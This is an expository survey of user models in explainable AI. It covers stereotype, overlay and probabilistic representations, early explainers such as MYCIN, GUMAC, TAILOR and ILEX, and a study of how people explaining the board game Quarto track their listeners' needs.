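# User models for explainable AI: what an explanation system needs to know about the person it is explaining to

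## What a user model is and why an explainer might need one

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), collects some definitions that require a system to expose its inner workings and others that require only that people can make sense of its results. Either way, the people receiving explanations differ in what they know and what they are trying to do. A *user model* is the information a system holds about a particular person and uses to choose what to tell them. Programmers have built user models since the 1970s, at first for programs that recommended books or taught students, but explainable AI has only partly adopted the idea.

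### One prediction, three users

QCancer is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a fictitious patient, Joyce Acorn. She is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day, and has had a month of indigestion with growing difficulty swallowing and little appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. One of the study's explanations lists, for each of six features, how much the predicted risk would change if that feature alone matched a healthy baseline patient's. The risk would fall by 30.8 percentage points without the difficulty swallowing, by 28.7 if she were 40 instead of 65, and by 22.1 without the indigestion.

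Joyce's physician has to decide whether to refer her. UK guidelines set the threshold for referral at 3%, so the predicted risk nearly settles the matter if the physician believes it. A clinician's reasons for believing a prediction are less obvious than they seem. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows clinicians who worked with a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The developers first showed them predictions without explanations, to find out what they would ask. The developers had expected questions about how the model worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgment. A graph of the prediction for each five-second window helped because they could look at the moments the system had flagged and decide whether they agreed.

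A medical student may not know the 3% threshold or why trouble swallowing weighs so heavily, and needs to learn enough to judge the next patient. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) suggested giving less experienced doctors more detailed explanations.

Joyce herself needs everyday words and some idea of what happens next. For patients, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) puts comprehensibility and reassurance first. It also warns that counterfactuals, which state what the prediction would have been had some input differed, may help doctors and confuse patients. This is a design proposal, and it only loosely fits the data from Rago and colleagues, who tested their explanations on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The list about Joyce is entirely counterfactual,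 yet the public rated it fairly easy to understand when it was written as sentences (6.55 out of 10, against 5.49 for the same content as a bar chart). The students rated the two formats about equally (6.73 and 6.81). The groups therefore differed over format, but only in how well they thought they understood.

### Terms

The *explainer* is the person or system that gives the explanation. The *user* is the person who receives it (some papers say *explainee*), and the *explanandum* is the thing being explained, here the figure of 31.9%. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that its success depends on what the user already knows and wants to do.

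Adapting an older definition, *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) defines a user model as a source of knowledge in the system that contains explicit assumptions about any aspect of the user that may matter to the dialogue. Every program embodies assumptions about its users, for example that they can read a bar chart, but explicit assumptions are recorded separately, so the system can look them up and correct them.

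A user model differs from the user's *mental model*, which is the user's own understanding of the system or the explanandum. Suppose Joyce reads the percentages as shares of her risk. Her mental model is then mistaken, because the six figures sum to about 108, far above 31.9. If the system stores an entry such as "probably reads the percentages as shares", that entry belongs to the user model, and it may also be mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues describe a user model as a computer's model of the user's mental model. This report uses the term more broadly, to include records of someone's goals or preferences. Psychologists call a human explainer's picture of a listener a *partner model*.

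### What a user model can hold

| Content | Example for someone reading about Joyce | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: what the user knew about the domain beforehand | Ten years in primary care | Hardly at all during use |
| Understanding: what the user has grasped of the explanandum so far | Knows the threshold, has not met the baseline patient, takes percentages for shares | Within minutes |
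| Goal: what the user is trying to do or decide | Decide on a referral, then prepare to tell the patient | Within minutes |
| Interest: what the user wants to hear about | Smoking, but not body weight | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes over years |
| Momentary state | In a hurry, anxious, under high cognitive load | Within minutes |
| Lasting traits | Openness, working memory capacity | Over years, if at all |
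| Preferences | Sentences over charts | Slowly, for instance as skill grows |

*Cognitive load* is how much of the user's limited working memory is in use at the moment. Understanding covers both gaps and errors in what the user knows. The system can fill a gap by supplying the missing fact, but to fix an error it must offer a correction that the user will accept.

Goals are easy to overlook because users seldom state them. Kass and Finin imagine a student who asks a course advisor whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. The literal answer is no. A helpful advisor adds that Smith will teach it next year, or that Professor Jones is teaching it, or that Smith is teaching something else. The advisor can't tell from the question which of these would help, because that depends on whether the student wants Smith's version of the course, the course from anyone, or any course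 with Smith.

How a system should collect information about a user depends largely on how quickly that information changes. *User Models for Adaptive Hypermedia and Adaptive Educational Systems* (Brusilovsky and Millán, 2007) describes the user's goal as the most changeable feature, since it can shift several times in one session. Knowledge can also change within a session, through learning and forgetting. A user's profession and prior experience are stable and hard to infer from behaviour, so the system should ask about them once. Researchers usually measure traits with psychological tests. Brusilovsky and Millán classify mood and cognitive load as "context" because a system detects them in the moment rather than inferring them from long observation. Such entries need an expiry date, since knowing that a user was in a hurry is useless a day later.

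The more a user model stores, the more combinations of values there are, and the designer has to decide what the system should do for each one. The seven kinds of information in the table, with three possible values each, already make 3⁷ = 2,187 profiles.

### Three ways to represent what a user knows

Take a medical student who opens the explanation of Joyce's prediction, and three facts that the student may or may not know:

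- **Threshold:** a risk above 3% calls for referral.
- **Baseline:** the figures compare Joyce with a healthy 40-year-old woman.
- **One at a time:** each figure comes from changing a single feature, so the figures do not add up to the total.

A *stereotype* is a default profile for a group. Rich (1979) first set out the idea in full in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*. Her stereotypes consist of attributes, each with a value and a rating of how confident the system should be in that value. An event that activates a stereotype is called a *trigger*. Here a login from a medical school could trigger the profile "medical student", which marks threshold and baseline as known and one-at-a-time as unknown. Stereotypes are attractive because a single clue fills in the whole record. But the record may be wrong about this student, who could be in the first week of the course. Kass and Finin describe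 how to recover. If the student doesn't know the threshold, the system overrides that one default, but if the person is actually a patient on a borrowed account, it must discard the whole profile.

An *overlay* starts from the facts the system contains and marks each one as known or unknown to this user. If the student has mentioned the threshold and asked who the baseline patient is, the overlay marks "threshold" as known and "baseline" as unknown, whatever is typical of medical students. There is no evidence yet about "one-at-a-time", and a careful designer keeps "no evidence" separate from "unknown". Because an overlay can only represent the user's knowledge as a subset of the system's, it cannot represent a false belief, such as a student's belief that the percentages are shares. Tutoring researchers therefore added catalogues of typical errors, in what they call *bug* or *perturbation*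 models. According to Brusilovsky and Millán, these are much harder to build, and few systems outside problem-solving tutors have used them.

The third option is a *probability* for each fact. Brusilovsky and Millán illustrate it with a pupil who may or may not know how to add. Their numbers serve equally well for one-at-a-time. Before any evidence, the chance that the student knows it is 0.2. A student who knows it answers a test question correctly with probability 0.99 (the remaining 0.01 allows for slips), and a student who does not know it guesses right with probability 0.02. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

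P(knows | correct) = (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.93.

The estimate depends heavily on the guessing rate. If the question offers four options, a student who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and replacing 0.02 with 0.25 lowers the estimate to about 0.50. A second correct answer, to another four-option question, would raise it to about 0.80. An overlay with only two marks cannot represent the difference between these cases.

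Designers often combine the three. A stereotype can supply starting values for a new user, which the system then replaces as it gathers evidence about that person. The system can also use links between facts to infer what a user knows. Someone who has clearly grasped one-at-a-time has probably grasped the baseline, because one-at-a-time makes little sense without it.

### The update loop

Whatever the representation, the system uses it in a loop. It observes the user, updates the model, chooses an explanation, and observes again.

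Suppose the model lists the threshold as known to the student and the baseline as unknown, so the system leaves out the threshold and adds a line about the baseline patient. The student clicks a smiley. This is a *backchannel*, a brief signal that does not take over the conversation, and it is weak evidence because people also nod at things they have not followed. Then the student asks whether the swallowing is almost the whole risk. This is *substantive feedback*, a question or statement with content. It is far more informative because it suggests that the student takes the figures for shares, which would make 30.8 out of 31.9 almost everything. The system lowers its estimate for one-at-a-time and records the likely error. In its next explanation, it points out that changing Joyce's age alone would also take away 28.7 points, so the figures cannot be shares. It then has to watch for a reaction,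 because the student may not have understood the new explanation either.

*SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes an explainer of roughly this design. It uses Bayesian inference to update uncertain estimates of a listener's stable and changing features from the listener's feedback. This updating can also continue across conversations. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that remembers its earlier interactions with a user and uses them to estimate what will be new to that person.

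Asking users their profession is simpler than inferring it, but Rich distrusted direct questions about many other things. Too many questions annoy people, and psychological experiments had already shown that people report their own thinking poorly. A student with a misconception doesn't know it is one, so can't report it as such. A system that infers what users know must be able to withdraw a conclusion, either because it was wrong or because the user has since learned something. Kass and Finin add that the system should not remove contradictions from its record of a user's beliefs. People hold inconsistent beliefs, and a student may well recite the one-at-a-time rule and still add the figures.

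### One explanation for everyone

There is a much cheaper option: write one good explanation, show it to everyone, and answer whatever they ask next.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, found that most proposed systems give everyone the same explanation, which they consider a failing. An expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) called personalisation in explainable AI "virtually non-existent". Mueller and colleagues also suggest that users might simply request an explanation, since an algorithm can hardly foresee when someone needs one. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) calls this the simplest approach. Users can also follow up on an explanation in several ways listed in Weld and Bansal's survey, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018),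 such as asking why the system did not predict some other outcome, asking for more detail about one group of cases, or changing an input to see what happens. Weld and Bansal favour modelling the user's background as well, but argue that even an accurate user model will leave some questions open.

There is also evidence that some information a user model might hold makes little difference. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 lay people checked comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or not, with the most influential words highlighted. The study recorded age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness were related to how well people actually understood the explanations, and the paper questions whether fine-grained personalisation is worth pursuing. This counts against including the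 traits row of the table in a user model, and somewhat against including expertise. The study did not test the value of modelling goals or current understanding, since it gave everyone the same task and did not adapt anything to what a participant had understood so far.

Follow-up questions only help if the user notices that there is something to ask. Rago and colleagues gave their participants four descriptions of what the percentages meant. Only one was correct, and the wrong ones included the "shares" reading. Members of the public did no better than chance, and medical students did better than chance for only one of the two explanation methods in the study. Rago and colleagues concede that the task may have been too hard. Still, the same people rated their understanding at around 6 out of 10, and someone who feels reasonably sure of a wrong reading has no reason to query it. A fixed explanation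 can also cause a smaller problem for users who already understand what it explains. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, point out that it can wrongly signal to them that they do not.

Rich gave two conditions for building models of individual users: the users must differ from one another, and the system must be able to vary what it does. Kass and Finin add two considerations, who is responsible for making the communication work and how serious the consequences of a wrong assumption would be. A physician can question a prediction and overrule it, so a fixed explanation may work well. Joyce is less able to do either. In both cases, a fair test compares the user model with a fixed explanation that the user can ask questions about. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of adaptation may come from the chance to ask questions.

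## Expert systems and a museum guide: early explainers with user models

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules its developers have collected from experts. Because it stores the rules as separate statements, it can show which ones led to a piece of advice. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* (Kass and Finin, 1988) cites a survey in which physicians called this ability the most important requirement for a medical advice program. But the usual way of producing these explanations did not take into account who was reading them.

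### Reciting the rules

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, is the standard example. When it asked for a piece of information, the user could type "WHY?", and MYCIN replied with the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion the rule would allow. This feature grew out of commands for debugging the rules, and it suits that job well. An investment adviser that worked the same way might ask a client for her yearly income and, when she asked why, reply that it needs yearly income to determine required income. That answer would be enough for a programmer checking the rules, but the client would learn nothing from it unless she already knew that "required income" means the regular income her investments must produce, and why that should affect the choice between a bond and a share.

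Recitation has two further faults, which affect experts as well. It describes the steps without justifying them, since a rule seldom includes its author's reason for writing it. It also ignores what the user is comparing the answer with. Kass and Finin illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked him in prison why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over other targets. A system that records only the rules it used can't explain why it rejected the alternatives. Some later systems recorded the alternatives too, but a system still has to work out which one the user has in mind, and for that it needs information about the user.

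### What makes an explanation good

Kass and Finin take their definition of explaining from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. A speaker explains why something is so by making a statement if the speaker intends the hearer to understand why it is so, believes the statement is a correct answer, and intends the statement itself to produce the understanding (telling someone which book to read doesn't count). The hearer need not understand. A lecture that nobody follows is still an explanation, so a system can explain without a user model. To explain well, it has to predict the effect on a particular hearer. Kass and Finin therefore judge an explanation by how well one could expect it to work, using the criteria of relevance, convincingness and understandability.

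Relevance depends mostly on goals and plans. In their 1989 article, Kass and Finin distinguish the immediate goal of a question from the task behind it. A traveller who asks when the next train leaves for the airport wants to know the time so that she can board the train. If she adds that her plane leaves at 5:15, she has revealed a plan, meaning a sequence of steps towards a goal. If no train will get her there in time, reading out the next departure would answer her question but leave her to miss the flight, so a clerk who understands her plan tells her the train will arrive too late and perhaps suggests a taxi.

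Users' plans were hard for programs to recognise. WIZARD, a help program for the VAX/VMS operating system, had a library of inefficient methods and interrupted when a user's commands completed one of them. This approach works only for plans that the designers anticipated.

Whether an explanation convinces a user depends on what that user believes. A sound argument can fail because the user doubts a premise, and some users will accept an analogy from familiar facts more readily than a deduction from unfamiliar ones. Kass and Finin keep soundness as a separate requirement that doesn't vary with the user. They are right to, because a system that aimed only at acceptance could succeed by agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs.

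To make its explanations understandable, the system needs information about what the user knows. Kass and Finin want explanations to be short, well organised, in familiar terms and of a type that suits the hearer. They reduce most of these requirements to the effort the hearer has to make, both to take in the words and to work out what the speaker left unsaid. Cutting a step from an explanation leaves the hearer with less to take in but more to work out. Someone who knows the missing step can supply it with almost no effort, but for someone who doesn't, the effort may be too great, so no single length is best for everyone.

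Preferences get the least attention. Kass and Finin list them with goals as something a relevant explanation should respect, and the 1989 article notes that the wording and order of an answer can change its impact, but neither paper works out how a system should use preferences.

### Eavesdropping on the dialogue

All this needs a user model, and in 1988 the usual ways of getting one looked unattractive because stereotypes took a long time to write and direct questions had the drawbacks that Rich had pointed out. Kass and Finin proposed "eavesdropping", which means inferring what users believe from what they say while getting advice. They based their inference rules on transcripts of a Philadelphia radio programme on which callers asked a financial expert about their money. Their program, GUMAC (General User Model Acquisition Component), applies the rules to conversations with an investment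 adviser. The rules assume that the user is cooperating, and so says things that are true, relevant and sufficient.

- *Direct statement.* If a cooperative user tells the system P, then the user believes P. Someone who mentions a $10,000 Treasury bill at 7½% also knows something about Treasury bills, and knows that they have an interest rate and a face value.
- *Relevancy.* If the system is pursuing goal G and the user offers P, then the user believes that P helps to achieve G. This rule can pick up mistakes. A user who answers a question about income with his property tax evidently thinks that property tax counts towards income.
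- *Sufficiency.* Suppose the system needs a piece of information for its current goal and the user doesn't supply it. Then the user either doesn't know the goal, doesn't think the information relevant, thinks the system can manage without it, or thinks he can't provide it.
- *Generalisation.* A user who knows three kinds of a thing knows the general kind. Someone who has mentioned a savings account, a checking account and a certificate of deposit knows what bank securities are.

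Other rules draw further conclusions from these. Under one such rule, a user who knows every step of a plan that he must carry out also knows the goal that the plan achieves.

Kass and Finin apply the rules to two invented investors with identical finances. Each has $10,000 to invest, and the system asks each for his yearly income, which it calculates by adding up income from employment, retirement, a spouse and investments. The first investor replies that he earns $35,000, that his wife makes $15,000 and that they get $5,000 from their investments. GUMAC infers from the direct statement rule that he knows about the kinds of income he mentions, and from the relevancy rule that he believes each contributes to the total. He gives similarly full details about his obligations, and GUMAC concludes that he knows how an adviser works out required income and acceptable risk.

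The second investor says only that he earns $35,000. The system has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and how much she makes. The sufficiency rule now applies, and GUMAC models him as not knowing several of the connections that the first man knows.

The system recommends growth stocks to both. When the first investor asks why, it leaves out his income and tolerance for risk and explains the choice of security. He hasn't mentioned the term "debt securities", so the system gives bank securities and Treasury bills as examples, which the user model lists as familiar to him. For the second investor, the system starts with his finances. It explains that he has few obligations, which it defines as "things you will need to pay for", and that the couple's income more than covers them, so his new investments don't need to provide regular income. Kass and Finin suggest giving him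 the explanation in pieces and checking after each one that he has understood it.

The inference about the second man is less certain than it seems, because the system asked for "your yearly income" and he may have taken "your" to mean his own. None of the sufficiency rule's four alternatives quite covers someone who answered the question as he understood it, or someone who left out retirement income because he had none, as the first investor presumably did. Kass and Finin accept that the rules will make mistakes, and they treat every conclusion as provisional. They also concede that a practical system should start from a generic profile instead of a blank model.

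Kass and Finin never tested any of this on users. They translated the investors' sentences into logical notation by hand, because the program had no component for reading English. They also built no explanation generator, so the two explanations are samples of what one could produce. They did show that a short, ordinary conversation contains enough evidence to distinguish two people who would need different explanations. They did not establish whether real investors would have understood more, and they point out that nobody yet had an objective way to tell which of two explanations was better.

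### TAILOR: describing parts or tracing a process

In GUMAC's examples, the novice gets the same kind of reasoning as the expert, but more of it. In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), Cécile Paris argued that novices need a different kind of information. She compared how different books describe the same devices. Adult encyclopedias and a Chevrolet manual for mechanics mostly list a device's parts and their properties, while junior encyclopedias, school textbooks and a car manual for beginners mostly trace how it works. Collier's Encyclopedia begins its account of the telephone handset with a receiver and a transmitter in a single housing, then describes each. Britannica Junior begins with someone speaking and follows the sound waves to a metal disc, the diaphragm, whose vibrations vary an electric current.

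Paris's explanation is that experts can work out for themselves how a telephone's parts work together, so describing the process would be redundant, while novices can't work it out from a list of parts. Paris presents this link to expertise as a postulate. The books don't establish it, because children's encyclopedias differ from adult ones in more than the reader's assumed expertise.

Cécile Paris's program TAILOR uses a model of what the user knows to decide how to describe a device. The model lists the objects the user knows and the basic concepts, such as electricity, that the user understands. Knowing an object means knowing what it is for and how its parts achieve that. Before describing a device, TAILOR checks whether the user knows it, a more general kind of device to which it belongs, or at least half of the parts that matter to its function. If any of these is true, TAILOR describes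 the device's parts. Otherwise, it traces the process by which the device works. It then makes the same kind of check for each part, so one description can mix the two styles.

A user who knows about loudspeakers and understands electricity asks TAILOR what a telephone is. Two parts matter to the telephone's function: the transmitter, which is a kind of microphone, and the receiver, which is a kind of loudspeaker. The user knows about one of the two, which is just enough for TAILOR to begin by listing parts. When it reaches the transmitter, it finds neither "transmitter" nor "microphone" in the user model, so it switches to describing how the part works: a person's speech makes sound waves hit the diaphragm, the diaphragm vibrates, and the vibration makes the current vary. TAILOR then returns to listing parts and describes the receiver in one sentence: "The receiver is a loudspeaker with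 a small aluminium diaphragm." If the user had also known about microphones, TAILOR would have described the transmitter just as briefly. It can produce eight different descriptions of a pulse telephone in this way.

TAILOR uses the list of basic concepts to set how much detail it gives about a process. For example, when a vibrating diaphragm compresses grains of carbon, their resistance falls and more current flows through them. TAILOR includes such substeps only if the user understands the concepts involved. Otherwise, it leaves them out and offers to show them afterwards. A reader who knows some physics may therefore get a more detailed description than a complete beginner.

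Paris reports no test with readers, and says it would take a thorough psychological study to establish exactly when a program should change style. The threshold of half the parts is a guess. TAILOR also doesn't work out what the user knows, so someone has to supply the user model as input. It gives every user the same goal, to understand how the device works, although Paris acknowledges that someone buying a telephone needs different facts from someone repairing it.

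### ILEX: choosing what to put on a museum label

A printed museum label has to suit every visitor and can't refer to what the visitor has just seen, because people walk around in any order. ILEX, the Intelligent Labelling Explorer, generated labels on demand for an online version of the jewellery gallery at the National Museums of Scotland. *Conversation in the museum* (Oberlander, O'Donnell and colleagues, 1998) describes ILEX 2.0, the third version of the system, and *ILEX* (O'Donnell, Mellish and colleagues, 2001) describes its architecture. Visitors clicked on a picture of a piece of jewellery, read its label, and went on to another piece or asked for more.

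ILEX keeps three numbers between 0 and 1 for each fact it could mention. *Interest* is the fact's estimated value to the visitor. Jewellery made of paper, for example, scores highly because it is unusual. *Importance* is the fact's value to the museum, which wants visitors to learn how styles developed. *Assimilation* is the degree to which the visitor already knows the fact. The basic score of a fact is

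interest × importance × (1 − assimilation).

Each time a fact appears in a label, its assimilation rises by a set amount. This amount is normally 1, so one mention is enough, but it is lower for some facts, especially generalisations, which people may need to be told more than once.

The table shows the effect for a necklace. The interest values come from an example by Oberlander and colleagues, and the other numbers are made up. Suppose the first label mentions the first two facts, and that mentioning the second fact raises its assimilation by 0.5.

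| Fact | Interest | Importance | Score at first | Score after the first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The necklace is in the Organic style | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Organic jewellery usually draws on natural themes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Gerda Flockinger made the necklace | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the visitor returns to the necklace, the label no longer mentions its style, the generalisation is worth repeating, and the designer has moved up to second place. Swapping the two interest values, as Oberlander and colleagues did, produces a first label that names Flockinger before mentioning the style. ILEX also lowers the scores of facts distantly connected to the object, so that a label about a necklace doesn't turn into a biography. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a fact with an interest value of zero will never appear, however important the museum thinks it is.

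The museum's part of the formula came from watching a curator. In *An Architecture for Opportunistic Text Generation*, Mellish, O'Donnell and colleagues describe asking her to comment on an arbitrary series of exhibits. She used the objects to introduce general themes, returned to points she had made before, and linked each piece to earlier ones. ILEX imitates this by comparing exhibits. A visitor who looks at an Art Deco necklace, then at several Scandinavian pieces, and then at the necklace again gets a new label pointing out that both styles tend to have clean lines.

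Only assimilation, the record of what the visitor has been told, changes during a visit. Interest depends on whether the visitor is an expert, a child or a general adult, and the public version treated everyone as a general adult. A human guide can notice that someone keeps asking about designers, but ILEX never revised its interest values, whatever the visitor clicked on. Mellish and colleagues say they have no special theory of where the interest and importance values come from.

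ILEX came closer to a user test than the other two programs. In 1998 its developers were running laboratory trials that compared the normal version with one that reset assimilation after every label. The comparison was well chosen because it isolates the one part of the user model that changes. The trials measured behaviour, opinions and learning, but the 1998 papers report no results. Oberlander and colleagues knew of little evidence that people like pages whose text depends on what they read earlier. They also cite another researcher's work, in which users found context-sensitive hypertext unacceptable and did poorly on objective measures such as remembering their path through it. According to Androutsopoulos and colleagues, ILEX's successor, M-PIRO, generated descriptions in several languages and covered computer equipment for sale as well as museum exhibits.

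### When the user model is wrong

Johanna Moore and William Swartout, who helped build the expert-system framework on which Kass and Finin's investment adviser ran, objected to relying on user models at all. They argued that a user model will always be incomplete or wrong somewhere, so an explainer must be able to recover when the user says "I don't understand". A system that puts all its effort into getting the first explanation right, they said, has no way to recover if that explanation fails.

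The second investor's "your yearly income" makes the premise hard to dispute. The objection also exposes a weakness in TAILOR and ILEX, which both treat whatever they have told the user as something the user now knows. TAILOR adds the objects in each description to the user model, so someone who didn't understand its description of a microphone and asks again could get the list of parts, which is meant for people who already understand microphones. Paris notes that a repeated question suggests the first answer failed, but TAILOR doesn't use this clue. In ILEX, a visitor confused by a label can press "Say more", but will mostly get new facts instead of a clearer explanation of the old ones.

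To test whether recovery is enough on its own, suppose half of the users are novices, a short explanation takes 60 words and a long one 200, and novices understand only the long one. A system without a user model gives everyone the short version, and adds the long one if the user says "I don't understand". Experts then read 60 words and novices 260, for an average of 160. Adding a user model that sorts people correctly 80% of the time, while keeping the same means of recovery, lowers the average only to 150. If the model is right less than 70% of the time, people read more on average than they would without it. On these assumptions, Moore and Swartout are largely right, and an elaborate user model is hardly worth building.

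But the calculation assumes that every confused user speaks up. If half of them keep quiet, the system without a user model leaves half of the novices confused, and the system with one leaves a tenth. Other failures produce no complaint because the user isn't confused. An expert who gets the long version by mistake understands it but wastes time reading it. The traveller with a plane at 5:15 also understands the departure time, but she still misses her flight.

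A user model also helps a system recover from a misunderstanding. Kok (1991), in *A review and synthesis of user modelling in intelligent systems*, imagines a tax-advice system that asks for someone's "assessable income". The user doesn't understand, so the system asks instead for income before taxes minus deductions. A list of alternative wordings would be enough for that, but the system also lowers its estimate of the user's expertise. Its next question therefore avoids the word "solvency" and asks about cash compared with debts. Without a record of the first failure, the system would use the word and have to rephrase again.

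A user model also helps a system decide what to try next when an explanation fails. A user who says "I don't understand" hasn't identified what went wrong. If TAILOR recorded why it chose each part of a description, it could find that it had described the receiver so briefly only because the user model listed loudspeakers as known. It could then question that entry first, and the obvious second attempt would be to trace the process inside the receiver.

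## What people track when they explain a board game

The designers of the early programs had little evidence about what a good explainer keeps in mind. Cécile Paris inferred it from encyclopedias, and the developers of ILEX from one curator's commentary. For *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024), Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues asked explainers directly, to find out what an explainable AI system should store about its users. Nine students each explained a board game to another person and then told the researchers what they thought the listener had known and wanted at particular moments.

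### Quarto and the two sides of an artifact

Quarto is a two-player game with a four-by-four board and 16 pieces. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow, and no two pieces are the same. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share at least one property, such as four hollow pieces. Players take turns placing a piece chosen by their opponent, so a player can lose by handing over a piece that lets the opponent complete a line.

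Schaffer and colleagues analyse explanations with a theory from the philosophy of technology, which holds that anything people make for a purpose has two sides. *Architecture* is how the thing is built and works, which in Quarto means the pieces, the board and the rules. *Relevance* is what the thing is for and why it matters, which in Quarto includes strategy, the point of the rules and the reasons people play. As Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, the philosopher Peter Kroes argued that neither side is enough by itself. Describing only the mechanism leaves out what makes the object a tool, and describing only the function leaves the mechanism unexplained. Both of TAILOR's styles, listing parts and tracing a process, fall under Architecture.

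A listener who asks whether a diagonal line counts is asking about Architecture, while one who asks "Why should I give you that piece so that you can win?" is asking about Relevance. Many cases are less clear. For example, Schaffer and colleagues count the goal of the game as Architecture, whereas Terfloth and colleagues put victory conditions under Relevance.

### Nine explainers and fifty scenes

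The explainers were 21 to 32 years old and had learned Quarto for the study. Before meeting the listener, they answered questions about what that person probably knew about board games and enjoyed in them. They then explained Quarto so that the listener could win, without the game on the table. In a second interview, they answered the same questions and also said what the listener had understood, enjoyed and considered important in Quarto.

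Finally, the researchers played back scenes from a video of the explanation and asked what the listener had needed to know at that moment but did not yet know. They had looked for scenes in which someone made a substantial contribution, misunderstood something or corrected an error. They planned to show two scenes each from the start, middle and end of every explanation, but suitable scenes were hard to find, and they ended up with 15 from the start, 24 from the middle and 11 from the end.

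Coders divided the transcripts into segments, each about one aspect of the listener's knowledge or interests, and assigned 991 of them to Architecture or Relevance. They also separated *assumed interests*, which the explainer inferred, from *expressed interests*, which the listener voiced in a question or comment. Two coders both coded three of the nine cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

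The table gives the number of segments, with Architecture first and Relevance second.

| What the explainer talked about | Before meeting | Start (15 scenes) | Middle (24 scenes) | End (11 scenes) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of board games in general | 46 : 35 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 0 | 0 : 0 | 42 : 31 |
| Knowledge of Quarto | none | 50 : 12 | 88 : 32 | 31 : 14 | 92 : 55 |
| Assumed interests | 58 : 107 | 15 : 1 | 16 : 5 | 2 : 0 | 49 : 45 |
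| Expressed interests | none | 10 : 1 | 50 : 18 | 25 : 2 | 34 : 20 |

### Beliefs about what the listener knew

The explainers made many assumptions about listeners they had never met. They expected the listener to know that board games have goals, pieces and turns, and that people play them together. They based these assumptions partly on their own knowledge. Such a profile works like one of Rich's stereotypes, with the explainer's knowledge supplying the default values.

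Once the explanation was under way, explainers hardly mentioned board games in general. At the start they did most of the talking, and they based their beliefs about the listener largely on what they had already said. They believed the listener now knew the pieces, the goal and some rules, but not yet what a turn looked like. ILEX's assimilation score works similarly. In the middle the conversation became more of a dialogue, and explainers began to rely on the listener's questions, remarks and other signs of understanding. Relevance made up 19% of the segments about Quarto knowledge at the start, 27% in the middle, 31% at the end and 37% in the interviews afterwards. These shares are a better guide than the raw numbers, which fall at the end partly because there were fewer scenes.

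The counts show how often explainers talked about a type of knowledge, not how much of it they thought listeners had. One explainer's comment, "She needed my experience on how to recognize situations", counts as a segment about Relevance knowledge even though it describes a gap. The rising share means that explainers talked more about strategy as time went on, whether or not they believed the listener had grasped it.

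### Beliefs about what the listener wanted

Before the explanation, 65% of the segments about interests concerned Relevance. Eight of the nine explainers expected the listener to enjoy winning, and several mentioned strategy, company or becoming absorbed in a game. In the scenes from the start of the explanation, only 2 of 27 segments about interests concerned Relevance. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the explainers began with the pieces because they thought everyone knew what games are for.

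The drop may be due as much to the wording of the questions. In the first interview, the researchers asked what the listener enjoyed in board games. For the video scenes, they asked about the listener's "knowledge needs" instead, because pilot studies had shown that this wording produced fuller answers. Asking what someone enjoys tends to produce answers such as winning and company, while asking what they need to know tends to produce answers about rules. When the researchers asked about enjoyment again in the final interview, assumed interests split almost evenly between the two sides. The fall from 65% to 7% is therefore poor evidence that anyone's beliefs about the listener changed.

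Schaffer and colleagues also conclude that explainers struggled to anticipate interests in Relevance. In the middle scenes, explainers reported 18 such interests that listeners had expressed and only 5 that they had assumed, and the 5 were broad remarks that the coders had also assigned to Architecture. Listeners had to ask about strategy, or why the opponent picks the piece, before the explainer realised they wanted to know. But the proportions for Architecture are nearly the same, with 50 expressed interests and 16 assumed. The researchers also looked for scenes in which someone said something substantial, which favoured expressed interests. The numbers support the broader conclusion that explainers learned about most interests, in both Architecture and Relevance, by hearing listeners express them.

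Explainers had listed strategy among the stranger's likely interests beforehand, but this did not help them predict when the listener would want to hear about strategy in Quarto. A user model entry such as "likes strategy games" would be similarly unhelpful to a system that has to choose its next sentence.

### Why they stopped

At the end of the explanations, listeners mostly wanted details about the pieces. Explainers believed the listeners had understood most of the game, but also named things the listeners still lacked. In a shorter account of the study, *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, Schaffer and colleagues distinguish these gaps by how much they mattered. Missing Architecture, such as not having a clear picture of the pieces, seemed unimportant for playing. Missing Relevance seemed important because it concerned how the parts of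 the game fit together and what to do in a particular position, but explainers thought listeners would have to learn this by playing.

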